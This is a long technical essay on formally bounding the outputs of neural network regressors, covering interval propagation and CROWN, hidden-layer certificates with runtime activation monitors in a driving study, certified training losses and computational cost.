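If interval propagation bounds both the prefix and the suffix, stopping at the cut layer and starting again from a κ-box can't give a narrower output interval than going straight through. The proof needs only the fact that a larger starting box never leads to a narrower result.

This property holds for a single neuron because its interval runs from the exact minimum to the exact maximum over the box that enters its layer, and enlarging the box cannot raise the minimum or lower the maximum. The ReLU preserves the order of the endpoints, so the next layer also receives a larger box, and the same argument applies to every later layer up to the output. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* proves the property, under the name inclusion monotonicity, for feedforward networks with suitable activation functions.

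Let B be the box that interval propagation computes at the cut layer from the ε-box. By the formula for κ above, the κ-box contains B, so by monotonicity the output interval from the κ-box contains the output interval from B. Propagation straight from the input passes through B, so it gives the same output interval as B. The cut therefore never certifies a larger ε than direct propagation does. Clipping the κ-box at zero doesn't help, because B contains no negative activations and still fits inside the clipped box.

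In the example, both features can move by 2ε, so the κ-box is the same as B for ε up to 0.5, and intervals certify ε = 0.25 by either route.

The two bounds are no longer equal once the features have different ranges. With the first neuron rescaled by a factor of 10, as in the earlier example, the features move by 20ε and 2ε, and a single κ has to be 20ε. The output interval becomes 6 ± 66ε, and the certified ε falls from 0.25 to about 0.045. Using a separate radius κᵢ for each feature restores the certified ε to 0.25. A uniform κ is a convenient setting in a training loss, but there is no reason to use one when converting to ε.

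### What linear bounds lose at the cut

Linear relaxation can lose more tightness when it starts from a box at the cut layer, because it works by letting dependent terms cancel, and the box contains no information about which features depend on each other.

Linear bounds computed from the input give the exact output range [3, 9] at ε = 0.5 and certify the tolerance of 3. Covering the same inputs from the cut layer requires κ = 1, which gives the feature box [2, 4] × [0, 2]. The suffix equals h₁ + 3h₂ on this box, so its exact range there is [2, 10]. This range extends 1 too far at each end, and a more precise analysis of the suffix can't narrow it.

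The excess comes from two corners. The output is 10 at the features (4, 2), which the input (3, 1) produces, and 2 at the features (2, 0), which the input (1, 1) produces. Neither input is in the ε-box. For inputs in the box, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ is at most 5, but at (4, 2) the sum is 6.

An exact analysis of the suffix can therefore certify only the smaller box with κ = 0.75. Since κ = 2ε, this gives ε = 0.375. Every ReLU in the suffix is stable here, so linear relaxation is also exact on it, and the whole reduction from 0.5 comes from the box.

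The certificate for κ = 0.75 does cover some inputs that the one for ε = 0.5 misses. The inputs whose features lie in this κ-box are those with

|x₁ − 2| + |x₂ − 1| ≤ 0.75,

which form a diamond around (2, 1). The input (2.75, 1) belongs to it but is outside the square with ε = 0.5. The diamond even has a larger area than that square, 1.125 compared with 1. But the largest upright square that fits inside the diamond has ε = 0.375 and only half its area. Stating a hidden-layer guarantee as an input radius discards the other half, which may be a waste if the disturbances of interest are not box-shaped in the first place.

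### When a cut still helps

The proof about intervals applies only when the prefix bound is also an interval bound. If a tighter method is practical on only one part of the network, a cut can give a better guarantee than plain intervals. The table lists the largest radii for which each combination certifies Δ = 3 in the example.

| Cut | Prefix | Suffix | Certified κ | Conversion | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
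| None | – | Linear bounds throughout | – | – | 0.5 |
| None | – | Intervals throughout | – | – | 0.25 |
| k = 1 | Intervals | Exact | 0.75 | κ = 2ε | 0.375 |
| k = 1 | Intervals | Intervals | 0.5 | κ = 2ε | 0.25 |
| k = 2 | Linear bounds | Intervals | 1 | κ = 2ε | 0.5 |
| k = 2 | Intervals | Intervals | 1 | κ = 4ε | 0.25 |

Cutting at k = 1 and using the better method on the suffix raises the certified ε from 0.25 to 0.375. Cutting at k = 2 and using it on the prefix gives 0.5, the best possible value. The second cut doesn't loosen the bound because the features there, 2x₁ and 2x₂, depend on different inputs, so the reachable activations already fill an axis-aligned box. Trained networks may not have this property, but the example suggests cutting where the features depend on each other least.

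Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use a tighter method on the first layers to reuse an old safety proof when the set of inputs grows. In their example, two inputs range over [−1, 1], and interval propagation gives a neuron in the second layer the range [0, 12]. The old proof shows that the rest of the network is safe for every value in this range. When the inputs can reach 1.1, interval propagation gives [0, 12.4], which the old proof does not cover. An exact solver, applied to these two layers alone, finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still holds. The new maximum is well below 12 because interval propagation overestimated the original range, where the exact maximum is 6.

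A cut can also save work when many proofs share a suffix. If an earlier proof has certified a box at layer k, a new query whose box at that layer lies inside the certified one is proven without analyzing the suffix again. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed such containments in a digit classifier and conjectures two causes: computed boxes become less precise from layer to layer, which makes it easier for one to contain another, and the activations of similar images move closer together in later layers.

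Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured how often a stored box contains a query. Each query allows a chosen set of pixels in an image to take any value, and there were up to 75,000 queries per image. The share of queries contained in a stored box ranged from 0 per cent for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier to almost 99 per cent for a digit classifier trained to withstand altered patches. The choice of layer also had a large effect. For one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, the share was 0.5 per cent at the layers used in earlier work and 88.7 per cent at layers selected by a trial run.

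Das and colleagues also explain why a box can't simply be made large enough to contain every query. Any ReLU that is unstable for one query must be unstable for a box that contains them all, and every unstable ReLU loosens the bound on the suffix. The same applies to a κ-box that has to contain the features the prefix computes for every disturbed image. For some networks, no box is large enough to contain those features and small enough to keep the suffix bound sufficiently tight.

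### Assuming a set of features instead of proving it

For a network with many convolutional layers, every bound on the prefix that is practical to compute may be too loose. In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues avoid bounding the prefix by assuming that the features stay in a set built from the values observed on the training data. They prove a property of the suffix on that set and use a runtime monitor to report when the assumption fails.

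The study builds up to this in two lemmas. An output is unsafe if it satisfies a given list of linear inequalities. The first lemma is that if no vector of real numbers at layer k makes the suffix produce an unsafe output, then no image does, since every image produces some vector at that layer. This lemma is rarely useful, because the suffix will produce an unsafe output if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The second lemma replaces the space of all vectors with any set S that contains the layer-k features of every possible input. Methods such as interval propagation can compute such a set, starting from all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

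Cheng and colleagues reject this set as well. They report that verification from all possible images always produced counterexamples that looked nothing like a road. Some had no texture, and experts dismissed them. They therefore use a third set, S̃, which contains only the features of the training images and the points between them that the chosen shape includes. S̃ may leave out features that a real image produces, so the proof holds only when the monitor raises no alarm.

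This kind of proof covers the whole operating domain instead of the surroundings of one labelled image, so it has no label to compare the output with. An output interval over all road scenes would contain every waypoint the car might need. A useful property therefore has to restrict the scene, for example to roads that bend to the right, but nobody can write that condition as a constraint on pixels.

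To define the restriction, the study uses a small classifier h, trained on human-labeled images to predict from the features at layer k whether the road bends right. Verification then checks whether S̃ contains a feature vector v for which h(v) = 1 and s(v) is unsafe. The classifier and the suffix both take v as input, so the solver doesn't have to handle the image. Both are also small and piecewise linear, so mixed-integer linear programming can give an exact answer, with a yes-or-no variable for the state of each unstable ReLU.

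### What the Audi study could prove

The training data came from different lanes of a segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather. Cheng and colleagues proved, on the condition described, that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove the same for suggestions to steer straight.

They suspect that a limitation of the network itself causes the failure, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. When an exact solver fails to prove the property, it has found a feature vector in S̃ that violates it, and perhaps no image produces this vector. The property is also much stricter. A far-left waypoint on a right bend is wrong by a wide margin, whereas a gentle right bend and a straight road require nearly the same waypoint. A slight difference between where the classifier and the steering output separate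 the two is therefore enough to violate the property.

The shape of S̃ matters for the same reason. Because plain boxes were often too coarse, the study sometimes added the neuron differences described earlier, but in the example network the benefit depends on which relation is recorded. At ε = 0.5, the difference h₁ − h₂ stays between 1 and 3. The two corners of the feature box that widen the output range, (4, 2) and (2, 0), both have a difference of 2, so adding this constraint leaves the range at [2, 10]. The sum h₁ + h₂ stays between 3 and 5, which excludes both corners, so recording it instead gives the exact range [3, 9]. Neighbouring neurons have no special relationship in a fully connected layer, so their differences are an arbitrary choice, though they take little computation on a graphics processor.

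The proof lets the engineers know before release that this contradiction will not occur while the monitor raises no alarm, so they don't need to design a response to it. Without the proof, the car could still reject any contradictory pair in operation, because it computes both h(v) and the waypoint for every image.

### The statistical claim

All of this presupposes that h recognises right bends perfectly, on the training data and beyond. Cheng and colleagues also consider a classifier that makes mistakes, and distinguish four cases by their probabilities:

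| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | α | β |
| h = 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers every image with h = 1. A false positive, which has probability β, only makes the proof cover more images than necessary. The proof does not cover images where h misses a bend, which happens with probability γ. The study therefore claims the property with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on every training image where h missed a bend. The claim also depends on the monitored assumption about S̃, and γ has to be estimated from labelled images that resemble those in operation.

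The figure 1 − γ can look better than it is, because γ is a share of all images and not of the bends. Suppose that 5 per cent of images show a right bend and that h misses one bend in five. Then γ is 1 per cent and the guarantee reads 99 per cent, but the proof covers only 80 per cent of the bends. For rare and dangerous situations, the share of such situations that h misses, γ/(α + γ), would be the more honest number. (A missed bend is not necessarily steered wrongly, so either figure errs on the cautious side.)

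The approach also requires features that contain information about the property in question. A late layer's features may lack this information, as the near-random classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes showed.

### Monitors and false alarms

The proof is worth little if the monitor is constantly interrupting. In its simplest form, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, set out in a tutorial, the monitor stores for each neuron the range

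[lowest training value − δ, highest training value + δ]

with a small buffer δ, and warns when any neuron leaves its range. The verifier has to use the same ranges, buffer included. A larger buffer means fewer warnings and a harder proof.

The tutorial describes two refinements. One groups the training features into clusters and stores a box for each, which excludes the empty space between clusters. The suffix then needs one proof per box, and each is easier than the proof for a single large box. The other refinement allows a few neurons outside their ranges before it warns. This may be sensible for detecting strange images, but the proof does not cover features with even one neuron outside the box, so the absence of a warning no longer means that the proof applies.

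Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, computes the extra room from the network instead of using a fixed buffer. For each training image, interval propagation carries an ε-box from the input, or from an earlier hidden layer, to the monitored layer, and the monitor includes the whole resulting box. This is the same conversion from ε to κ, used here to guarantee that the monitor never warns about an input within ε of a training image. In the example, a monitor built from the input (2, 1) with ε = 0.5 accepts all features in [2, 4] × [0, 2]. For a tolerance of 3, the suffix proof fails on this box, and the largest ε for which it succeeds is 0.375.

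Cheng tested robust monitors on a network that computes waypoints from images on a laboratory race track. The best ordinary monitor gave a false alarm on 0.62 per cent of normal images, and its robust version on 0.125 per cent. The robust version detected dark conditions, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. Some monitors gave no false alarms, but they hardly ever warned about the unusual scenes.

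The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives ten images per second as a realistic rate. At that rate, 0.62 per cent means a false alarm about every 16 seconds, and 0.125 per cent means one every 80 seconds. False alarms probably come in clusters, since successive images are similar, but a car that slowed down or handed over control this often would still be unusable. The evaluation was preliminary and the improvement is real, but the lower rate is far too high for a conditional proof.

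Enlarging a monitor also has a drawback that the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which ReLUs in a layer are active for correctly classified training images and warn about any new pattern. They then enlarge the monitor by also accepting patterns that differ from a recorded one in up to a given number of neurons. The table below gives their results for a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images; the last column is calculated from the others.

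| Neurons allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors | Errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

As the monitor allows more neurons to differ, each warning becomes more meaningful, but the monitor misses more errors. With two differing neurons allowed, five out of six errors pass without a warning. On-off patterns also don't limit how large an activation can be. A suffix can therefore produce arbitrarily large outputs without any ReLU changing state, so a proof about a regression output needs activation ranges.

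Warnings can also help extend the proof. Cheng and Yan drove a one-tenth-scale model car with a network that outputs the horizontal position of the next waypoint. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, mainly because the tools could not handle more, and took the feature ranges from the training data plus a buffer. When driving produced features outside these ranges, they widened them and verified again. Reusing the stored intermediate ranges cut the time for the second proof to between 0.16 and 5.27 per cent of the time for the first. Someone still has to decide whether the image behind a warning was harmless before widening the ranges, or the procedure would gradually admit situations that the monitor is meant to catch.

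### An assumption that cannot fail

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, fix the range of the features in the architecture, so the features don't need to be monitored. A large model processes the camera image and a spoken or written task, and passes a short context vector to a small final network with two layers of 32 neurons. The large model ends in a tanh function, so every entry of the context vector lies between −1 and 1 for any image. The final network also receives a few direct measurements, such as 11 laser distances, and selects the robot's action.

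The property to prove is that, for given measurements, the action is safe for every context vector in the range. Such a proof covers every mistake the large model could make, including hallucinations, without any bound on the prefix. The final network does not satisfy the property everywhere, so the method maps the regions where it does. Elsewhere, a runtime shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary. The map is statistical, so with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the certified volume contains violations. In the experiments of Corsi and colleagues, the shielded robots committed no safety violations.

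The construction works because the laser distances alone determine whether moving forward is safe. A network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in front from a camera image has no second input like the laser distances. Its output has to change with the image features, so if the proof allows the features to take any value in their range, the output interval will be about as wide as the range of distances the network can output.

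## Training regression networks for narrow bounds, and how wide the bounds are

If a verifier returns an output interval that is too wide for the tolerance, an engineer can retrain the network so that the same verifier returns a narrower one. The endpoints L and U vary smoothly with the weights, except for kinks at the ReLUs, so gradient descent can reduce a loss computed from them just as it reduces ordinary prediction error.

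### From an interval to a loss

Write m for the midpoint of [L, U] and r for its half-width. If the clean input has a label y, the obvious loss is the square of the worst-case error, which can also be written as

E = |m − y| + r.

Reducing E lowers a proven limit on the error, whereas training on adversarial examples reduces only the error at the worst input an attack has found. However, E is positive for any network whose output depends on its input, because r is then positive. Cheng's interval loss can be zero for such a network because it penalizes only the part of the interval outside the tolerance.

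Some data sets contain a target interval [y_L, y_U] instead of a single label. An example is the range of stresses in a structure whose material properties are known only within limits. With m* and r* for the midpoint and half-width of the target, the loss can fit both endpoints:

(L − y_L)² + (U − y_U)² = 2(m − m*)² + 2(r − r*)².

An interval that is too narrow then gets the same penalty as one that is too wide by the same amount. The loss (m − m*)² fits only the midpoint, so it does not constrain the width.

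The losses below are for the example network at ε = 0.5, with the label 6 and the exact range [3, 9] as the target.

| Loss | Interval propagation, [0, 12] | CROWN, [3, 9] |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error, squared | 36 | 9 |
| Both endpoints | 18 | 0 |
| Midpoint only | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the network f with 3 + f/2 would reduce the endpoint loss for interval propagation to zero at this point. The computed interval would match the target, [3, 9], but the network's actual range would be only [4.5, 7.5], half as wide. Its midpoints would also be wrong at most other training points. Training therefore has to find weights that give tighter intervals, or it will produce a network that reacts too weakly.

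A simple case shows when the weak reaction wins under the worst-case loss. Let a single input x be spread evenly over [−R, R], with the label sx for some positive slope s, and let the network output tx. Suppose the computed half-width is ρ times the exact half-width tε. The worst-case error at x is then

(s − t)|x| + ρtε.

Minimising the average of its square gives the correct slope, t = s, as long as ρε ≤ R/2. Beyond that point the best slope falls, reaching zero at ρε = 2R/3. Looser bounds therefore make the loss favour a flatter network at smaller ε. With exact bounds, the network can keep the correct slope until ε is a quarter of the whole range of the data. With bounds 12 times too wide, the slope starts to fall at about 2 per cent of that range. A real network need not become this flat, because training can also reduce ρ, as it did in the interval-trained classifiers that Mao and colleagues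 measured.

### Interval widths for a simple function

Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained regression networks with several of these losses. The networks are surrogates that replace a computationally demanding physical simulation. The aim is to find the interval of possible outputs, given an interval for each uncertain input.

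The comparison included interval propagation and CROWN, each trained on endpoints or on midpoints, and three alternatives. The first is an ordinary network that takes both ends of each input interval and returns two numbers, with no proof that they enclose the output range. The second, the interval neural network, has an interval for every weight. The third trains a standard surrogate on single points, then uses an optimiser to search for its minimum and maximum. Like an attack, this search gives an inner estimate of the surrogate's range.

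The losses also include a penalty meant to keep the lower end from exceeding the upper end, which is zero for sound bounds. But the printed midpoint loss swaps the two ends, so it penalizes the square of the width, U − L. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the loss as leaving the width free, and the midpoint-trained intervals turned out very wide. If the code also swaps the ends, the penalty's weight must have been too small to have much effect.

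The simplest task is to fit the function sin(2x)·e⁻ˣ + 1 for x between 0 and π, with noise of standard deviation 0.025. The networks have three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Faza and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with 10 to 100 training intervals. They report the width ratio, which is the width of the predicted interval divided by that of the reference interval, and the coverage, which is the share of the reference interval that lies inside the predicted one.

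The optimiser's intervals had a width ratio of about 0.47. Faza and colleagues explain that the reference intervals include the noise, while the surrogate predicts only the average response. Even a perfect surrogate with exact bounds would therefore have a ratio well below 1.

This makes the optimiser a better baseline for measuring looseness than the reference. Midpoint-trained CROWN had ratios of 0.56 to 0.62, so its intervals were 20 to 30 per cent wider than the optimiser's. Midpoint-trained interval propagation had ratios of 2.8 to 3.7, or six to eight times the optimiser's width. These comparisons are rough because the networks were trained separately. For untrained ReLU networks of this size, the random-weight calculation gives a factor of about 11, so midpoint training seems to do little to tighten the intervals.

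After endpoint training on 25 or more samples, interval propagation had width ratios between 0.93 and 1.00 and a coverage of 81 to 84 per cent. Training has probably adjusted the looseness of the bound to account for the noise, and the network's own output probably varies less than the width of the interval. The interval is useful for prediction, but the guarantee covers only the noise-free function that the network computes.

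Computing the test intervals took 0.001 seconds with interval propagation, about 0.023 seconds with CROWN and about 217 seconds with the optimiser. These times are not strictly comparable, because the optimiser ran in different software from the two bound methods. But the interval neural network, the slowest direct method in the same software as the optimiser, took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which is still roughly a thousand times faster. The optimiser is a weak baseline here, because for a function of one variable, a fine grid of ordinary predictions would give nearly the same inner estimate in a small fraction of the time.

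### A field of outputs

The second task is to solve the differential equation g″(x) = 20u(x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with g = 0 at both ends. The input is a random forcing function u, sampled at 100 points, and the output is the solution g at 100 points. Faza and colleagues used DeepONet, a network whose branch takes the forcing and whose trunk takes the location where the solution is evaluated. The network combines products of their outputs to give the solution. The branch and trunk each have four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Only the forcing is uncertain, so the perturbation passes through the branch alone.

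The following table gives the width ratio and, after the slash, the coverage on 900 test functions.

| Training samples | Intervals, endpoints | Intervals, midpoint | CROWN, endpoints | CROWN, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 / 0.15 | 44 / 1.00 | 1.5 / 0.57 | 4.5 / 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 56 / 1.00 | 1.1 / 0.67 | 2.4 / 0.91 |
| 250 | 1.02 / 0.52 | 32 / 1.00 | 1.1 / 0.81 | 2.4 / 0.93 |
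| 500 | 2.07 / 0.69 | 13 / 1.00 | 1.1 / 0.90 | 2.2 / 0.97 |

The midpoint-trained intervals cover almost everything because they are tens of times as wide as the physical range. The equation does not require such wide intervals. Its solution depends linearly on the forcing, and raising the forcing anywhere never raises the solution. A network with weights of suitable signs could represent this relation with exact intervals, but training on midpoints does not favour those weights.

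The width ratio is not a measure of looseness, however. It is the product of two factors:

(computed width / network's exact width) × (network's exact width / physical width).

Looseness affects only the first factor, which is never below 1 for a sound bound. The second factor depends on how well the network has learned the physics and can be above or below 1. A ratio of 1.1 may therefore come from a tight bound on a good network or from a loose bound on a network that reacts too weakly.

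The physical width also shrinks to zero at the two ends, where g is fixed, in proportion to x(1 − x), so averaging the ratio point by point gives the ends great weight. An interval of constant width that matched the physical width in the middle would have an average ratio of about 2.6 on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. Some of the 2.2 to 4.5 for midpoint-trained CROWN may therefore come from a few points near the boundary, where a small absolute excess does little harm.

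Endpoint-trained intervals with 50 samples cover only 15 per cent of the reference. The propagation is sound, so each interval contains every output the network can produce for the allowed forcing functions, but most of the physical outputs lie outside it. With a width ratio of 0.80, well-centred intervals would cover about 80 per cent, so most of these intervals must be in the wrong place. A prediction-centred certificate could therefore hold for this network at a fairly small tolerance even though its predictions are wrong.

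Engineers may prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. For the differential equations, Faza and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric loss,

exp(a(y − ŷ)) − a(y − ŷ) − 1 with a = 3,

where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction. Underestimating by 1 costs about 16.1, and overestimating by 1 costs about 2.05. This suits the upper end of an interval. At the lower end, however, underestimation is the cautious error, because it widens the interval, and the same formula punishes it about eight times as heavily. The sign of y − ŷ has to be reversed there, a step the paper doesn't mention.

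### A shallower branch and less complete data

The third task is two-dimensional fluid flow through a porous medium, on a triangular domain with a notch. The methods differ much less there. With 150 training samples, midpoint-trained intervals were on average 2.5 times the physical width, compared with 2.1 for CROWN. With 750 samples, both ratios were 1.85, and both methods covered more than 97 per cent of the reference. Endpoint training gave ratios of 1.56 for intervals and 1.52 for CROWN, with coverage of 93 and 94 per cent respectively.

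A likely reason is that the branch has only one hidden layer in this task, with 128 neurons, instead of four hidden layers. Interval propagation loses information about dependencies at every layer, so when the path from the uncertain input to the output is short, there is little lost information for CROWN to recover. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and no experiment varied only the depth of the branch on the two-dimensional problem. Still, the result suggests keeping the path that carries the perturbation short and putting the remaining capacity in parts of the network that receive exact inputs.

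The training data in these experiments contained true output intervals. A simulator usually returns one output for each input, so Faza and colleagues also built target intervals from single points. They grouped similar inputs and took the minimum and maximum of the inputs and outputs in each group. But an interval built from a few points can miss part of the output range over the input box, and in 100 dimensions it is a poor estimate of that range.

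Endpoint training then fits the model to targets that are too narrow. On the one-dimensional equation, endpoint-trained CROWN's coverage dropped to 9 to 26 per cent. Midpoint-trained CROWN covered 71 to 86 per cent with intervals 1.1 to 1.4 times the physical width, because its widths came from the network's own response rather than from the faulty targets. Some of the interval-propagation runs failed to converge. On the porous-medium task, midpoint-trained intervals did best, covering 91 to 95 per cent.

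The better loss therefore depends on the data. When the target intervals are reliable and there are enough samples, fitting the endpoints gives narrow and reasonably accurate bounds. If the targets are guesses, it is safer to fit the midpoint and compute the width with a tight bounding method such as CROWN.

### Why CROWN can be looser than intervals

Training adapts a network to the bound used in the loss, so another bound may perform badly on that network, even if it is normally tighter. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found this with digit classifiers trained using interval bounds. The table gives the percentage of test images without a certificate.

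| ε | Verified with intervals | Verified with CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 24.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.7% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 16.8% | 99.6% |

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that CROWN can be looser than interval propagation only because of the lines it chooses to bound each ReLU. In the example network at ε = 1, CROWN's usual lower line, with slope 1, allowed a ReLU's activation to be negative, which interval propagation never does. Interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are horizontal. For an unstable ReLU, the lower line is at 0 and the upper one at u. If CROWN sets the lower line's slope, α, to 0 for every unstable neuron, its lower line is the same and its sloping upper line is never higher than u. Tighter lines cannot give a looser final bound, so CROWN with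 this choice is never looser than interval propagation.

Lyu and colleagues checked this on an interval-trained classifier for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Intervals left 70.10 per cent of 100 test images uncertified. The hybrid CROWN-IBP left 85.66 per cent uncertified with the usual slopes and 70.01 per cent with α = 0. A forward version of CROWN that takes less compute did far worse with the usual slopes. Its average lower bound on the gap between the correct class and the others was about −246,000, compared with 2.1 for intervals.

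With α = 0, CROWN was only slightly better than intervals. Most neurons in the interval-trained network were inactive for every allowed input, and both methods give exactly zero for those neurons. In a normally trained network, more than 95 per cent of the neurons were unstable, so CROWN had far more room to improve on intervals. The usual slopes also tend to give tighter bounds than α = 0 on normally trained networks, so when the training method is unknown, a verifier should compute bounds with both the usual slopes and α = 0, then intersect them.

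Inactive neurons block information as well as perturbations. Losing information may matter more for a distance estimate, which has to change steadily with the image, than for a class label. Lyu and colleagues tried an activation function that becomes flat again above an adjustable level, so that a neuron can be insensitive to small perturbations while its output is not zero. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this reduced the share of images that intervals could not certify from 70.8 to 67.3 per cent, and the share misclassified without any perturbation from 58.4 to 55.3 per cent.

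For classifiers, training on CROWN from the start has usually given worse results than training on intervals, although it avoids the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues suspect that linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large ε, because the weights in such networks stopped growing or shrank during training. Their method begins with the hybrid bound and gradually switches to intervals. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of uncertified images from 55.9 to 46.0 per cent.

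The regression results of Faza and colleagues do not show the same pattern. Endpoint-trained CROWN had much better coverage than endpoint-trained intervals at every sample size on the one-dimensional equation, but the intervals did better on the simple function. These networks are small and their target intervals have a definite width, so the results for classifiers may not apply well to them.

### Losses between an attack and an interval

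Newer training methods for classifiers use an estimate of the worst case that lies between the result of an attack and the interval bound. Melis and colleagues describe several of them:

- SABR carries a smaller box through the network. The box lies inside the full ε-box, close to an input found by an attack.
- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses interval propagation for the first part and an adversarial search for the second. A variant called STAPS starts from a smaller box, as SABR does.
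- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at an attacked input and the loss on the full interval.

All of these also apply to regression if the worst-case error replaces the classification loss. The table shows the estimates for the example network at ε = 0.5, where the true worst-case error is 3.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | Output 9 at (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
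| TAPS, cut at k = 1 | Highest output over [2, 4] × [0, 2] is 10 | 4 |
| SABR, box of radius 0.25 around (2.25, 0.75) | Interval [4.5, 10.5] | 4.5 |
| MTL-IBP with equal weights | Average of 3 and 6 | 4.5 |
| Full interval | Interval [0, 12] | 6 |

In TAPS, the interval bound makes the set at the cut too large, while the search may miss the worst point in that set, so the two errors partly cancel. The resulting estimate can be above or below the true value. It is useful for training but is not a certified bound, so the trained network still needs a sound verifier for the full ε-box.

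Like Cheng's method, TAPS places a box at a hidden layer, but it computes the box from the input. The box differs for every image, has a separate range for each neuron, and changes as the weights of the first part are trained. Rescaling the features also rescales this box, so the optimiser cannot reduce the loss by rescaling, though it can with an assumed κ-box. The TAPS loss is also lower when the first part moves the features less in response to a change in the image. Under a fixed κ, the first part affects only the box's centre, and nothing discourages it from amplifying a disturbance in the camera image.

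### Accuracy against certified robustness

The most extensive recent evidence on how much certified training reduces accuracy comes from classifiers. Melis and colleagues compared the methods above with their own, which adds a teacher network already trained on adversarial examples. A student network learns to match the teacher's outputs on clean images even when the student's own inputs are attacked, while an interval loss keeps its bounds narrow. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. An image counts as certified only if a complete verifier proves that the network classifies it correctly throughout the ε-box.

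| Training method | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full intervals | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| Student with teacher | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

The teachers reached 88.7 per cent accuracy at the smaller radius and 73.6 per cent at the larger one, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At the larger radius, making the network provable lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. All the methods have almost the same certified rate at that radius. The student leads the best earlier ReLU network, a different teacher-based method with 35.5 per cent, by 0.3 points, and a second run of the student with the same settings scored 0.2 points lower than the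 first.

Changing the architecture made a larger difference. SortNet, whose outputs never change by more than its input does, had 40.4 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 8/255. If the change in the input is measured by its largest coordinate, such a network also gives the regression bound f(x) ± ε without any propagation. If the target quantity changes faster than the input, the output has to be multiplied by a factor c, and the bound becomes f(x) ± cε. The width of this bound is known before training begins.

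Single rows in such tables can mislead, because every method has settings that trade accuracy for certified robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither measure can improve without worsening the other. They ran three searches of 100 trials each. At ε = 2/255, better settings raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' hybrid method by almost 6 percentage points over the best published result. At ε = 8/255, all four methods they studied, including plain interval training, contributed to the combined front. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

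Kaulen and colleagues also found that many published numbers are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. When they chose the settings on separate images, the resulting fronts were worse in every comparison.

For a regression network, the corresponding front would plot the average clean error against the share of test inputs certified at a given tolerance Δ. Each Δ needs its own curve, because the best setting at a tolerance of 10 pixels may be a poor choice at 3. The calculation with the slope s suggests that the curves should get worse abruptly once ρε is comparable to the spread of the data, so the results of a single trained network are weak evidence of what the method could achieve at another tolerance.

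## How the cost grows with network size

Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, because each layer multiplies its weights once with the centre and once with the radius. CROWN's computation grows roughly with the square of the depth, and the computation needed for an exact range can double with every additional unstable ReLU.

### Operations and memory

Take a fully connected network with L weight layers, n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and one output. A prediction takes about (L − 1)n² multiplications. To bound the neurons of layer i, CROWN starts from an n × n matrix of coefficients, with one row per neuron, and multiplies it by the weight matrices of the i − 1 earlier layers. Each product takes n³ multiplications, so all the hidden layers together take

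(1 + 2 + … + (L − 2)) n³ = ½(L − 1)(L − 2) n³,

once for the lower bounds and once for the upper ones. With seven layers of width 1,000, this is 15 matrix products for each end, or 30 billion multiplications in total, compared with 6 million for a prediction. With 14 layers, the 15 products become 78.

The last backward pass takes little computation for a regression network with one output, because it has only one row of coefficients. Nearly all the computation goes into finding the ranges of the hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP finds those ranges with interval arithmetic, which avoids the quadratic growth. Measured times differ less than the operation counts do, because graphics processors handle large matrix products efficiently. In the one-variable experiment by Faza and colleagues, CROWN took about 23 times as long as interval arithmetic.

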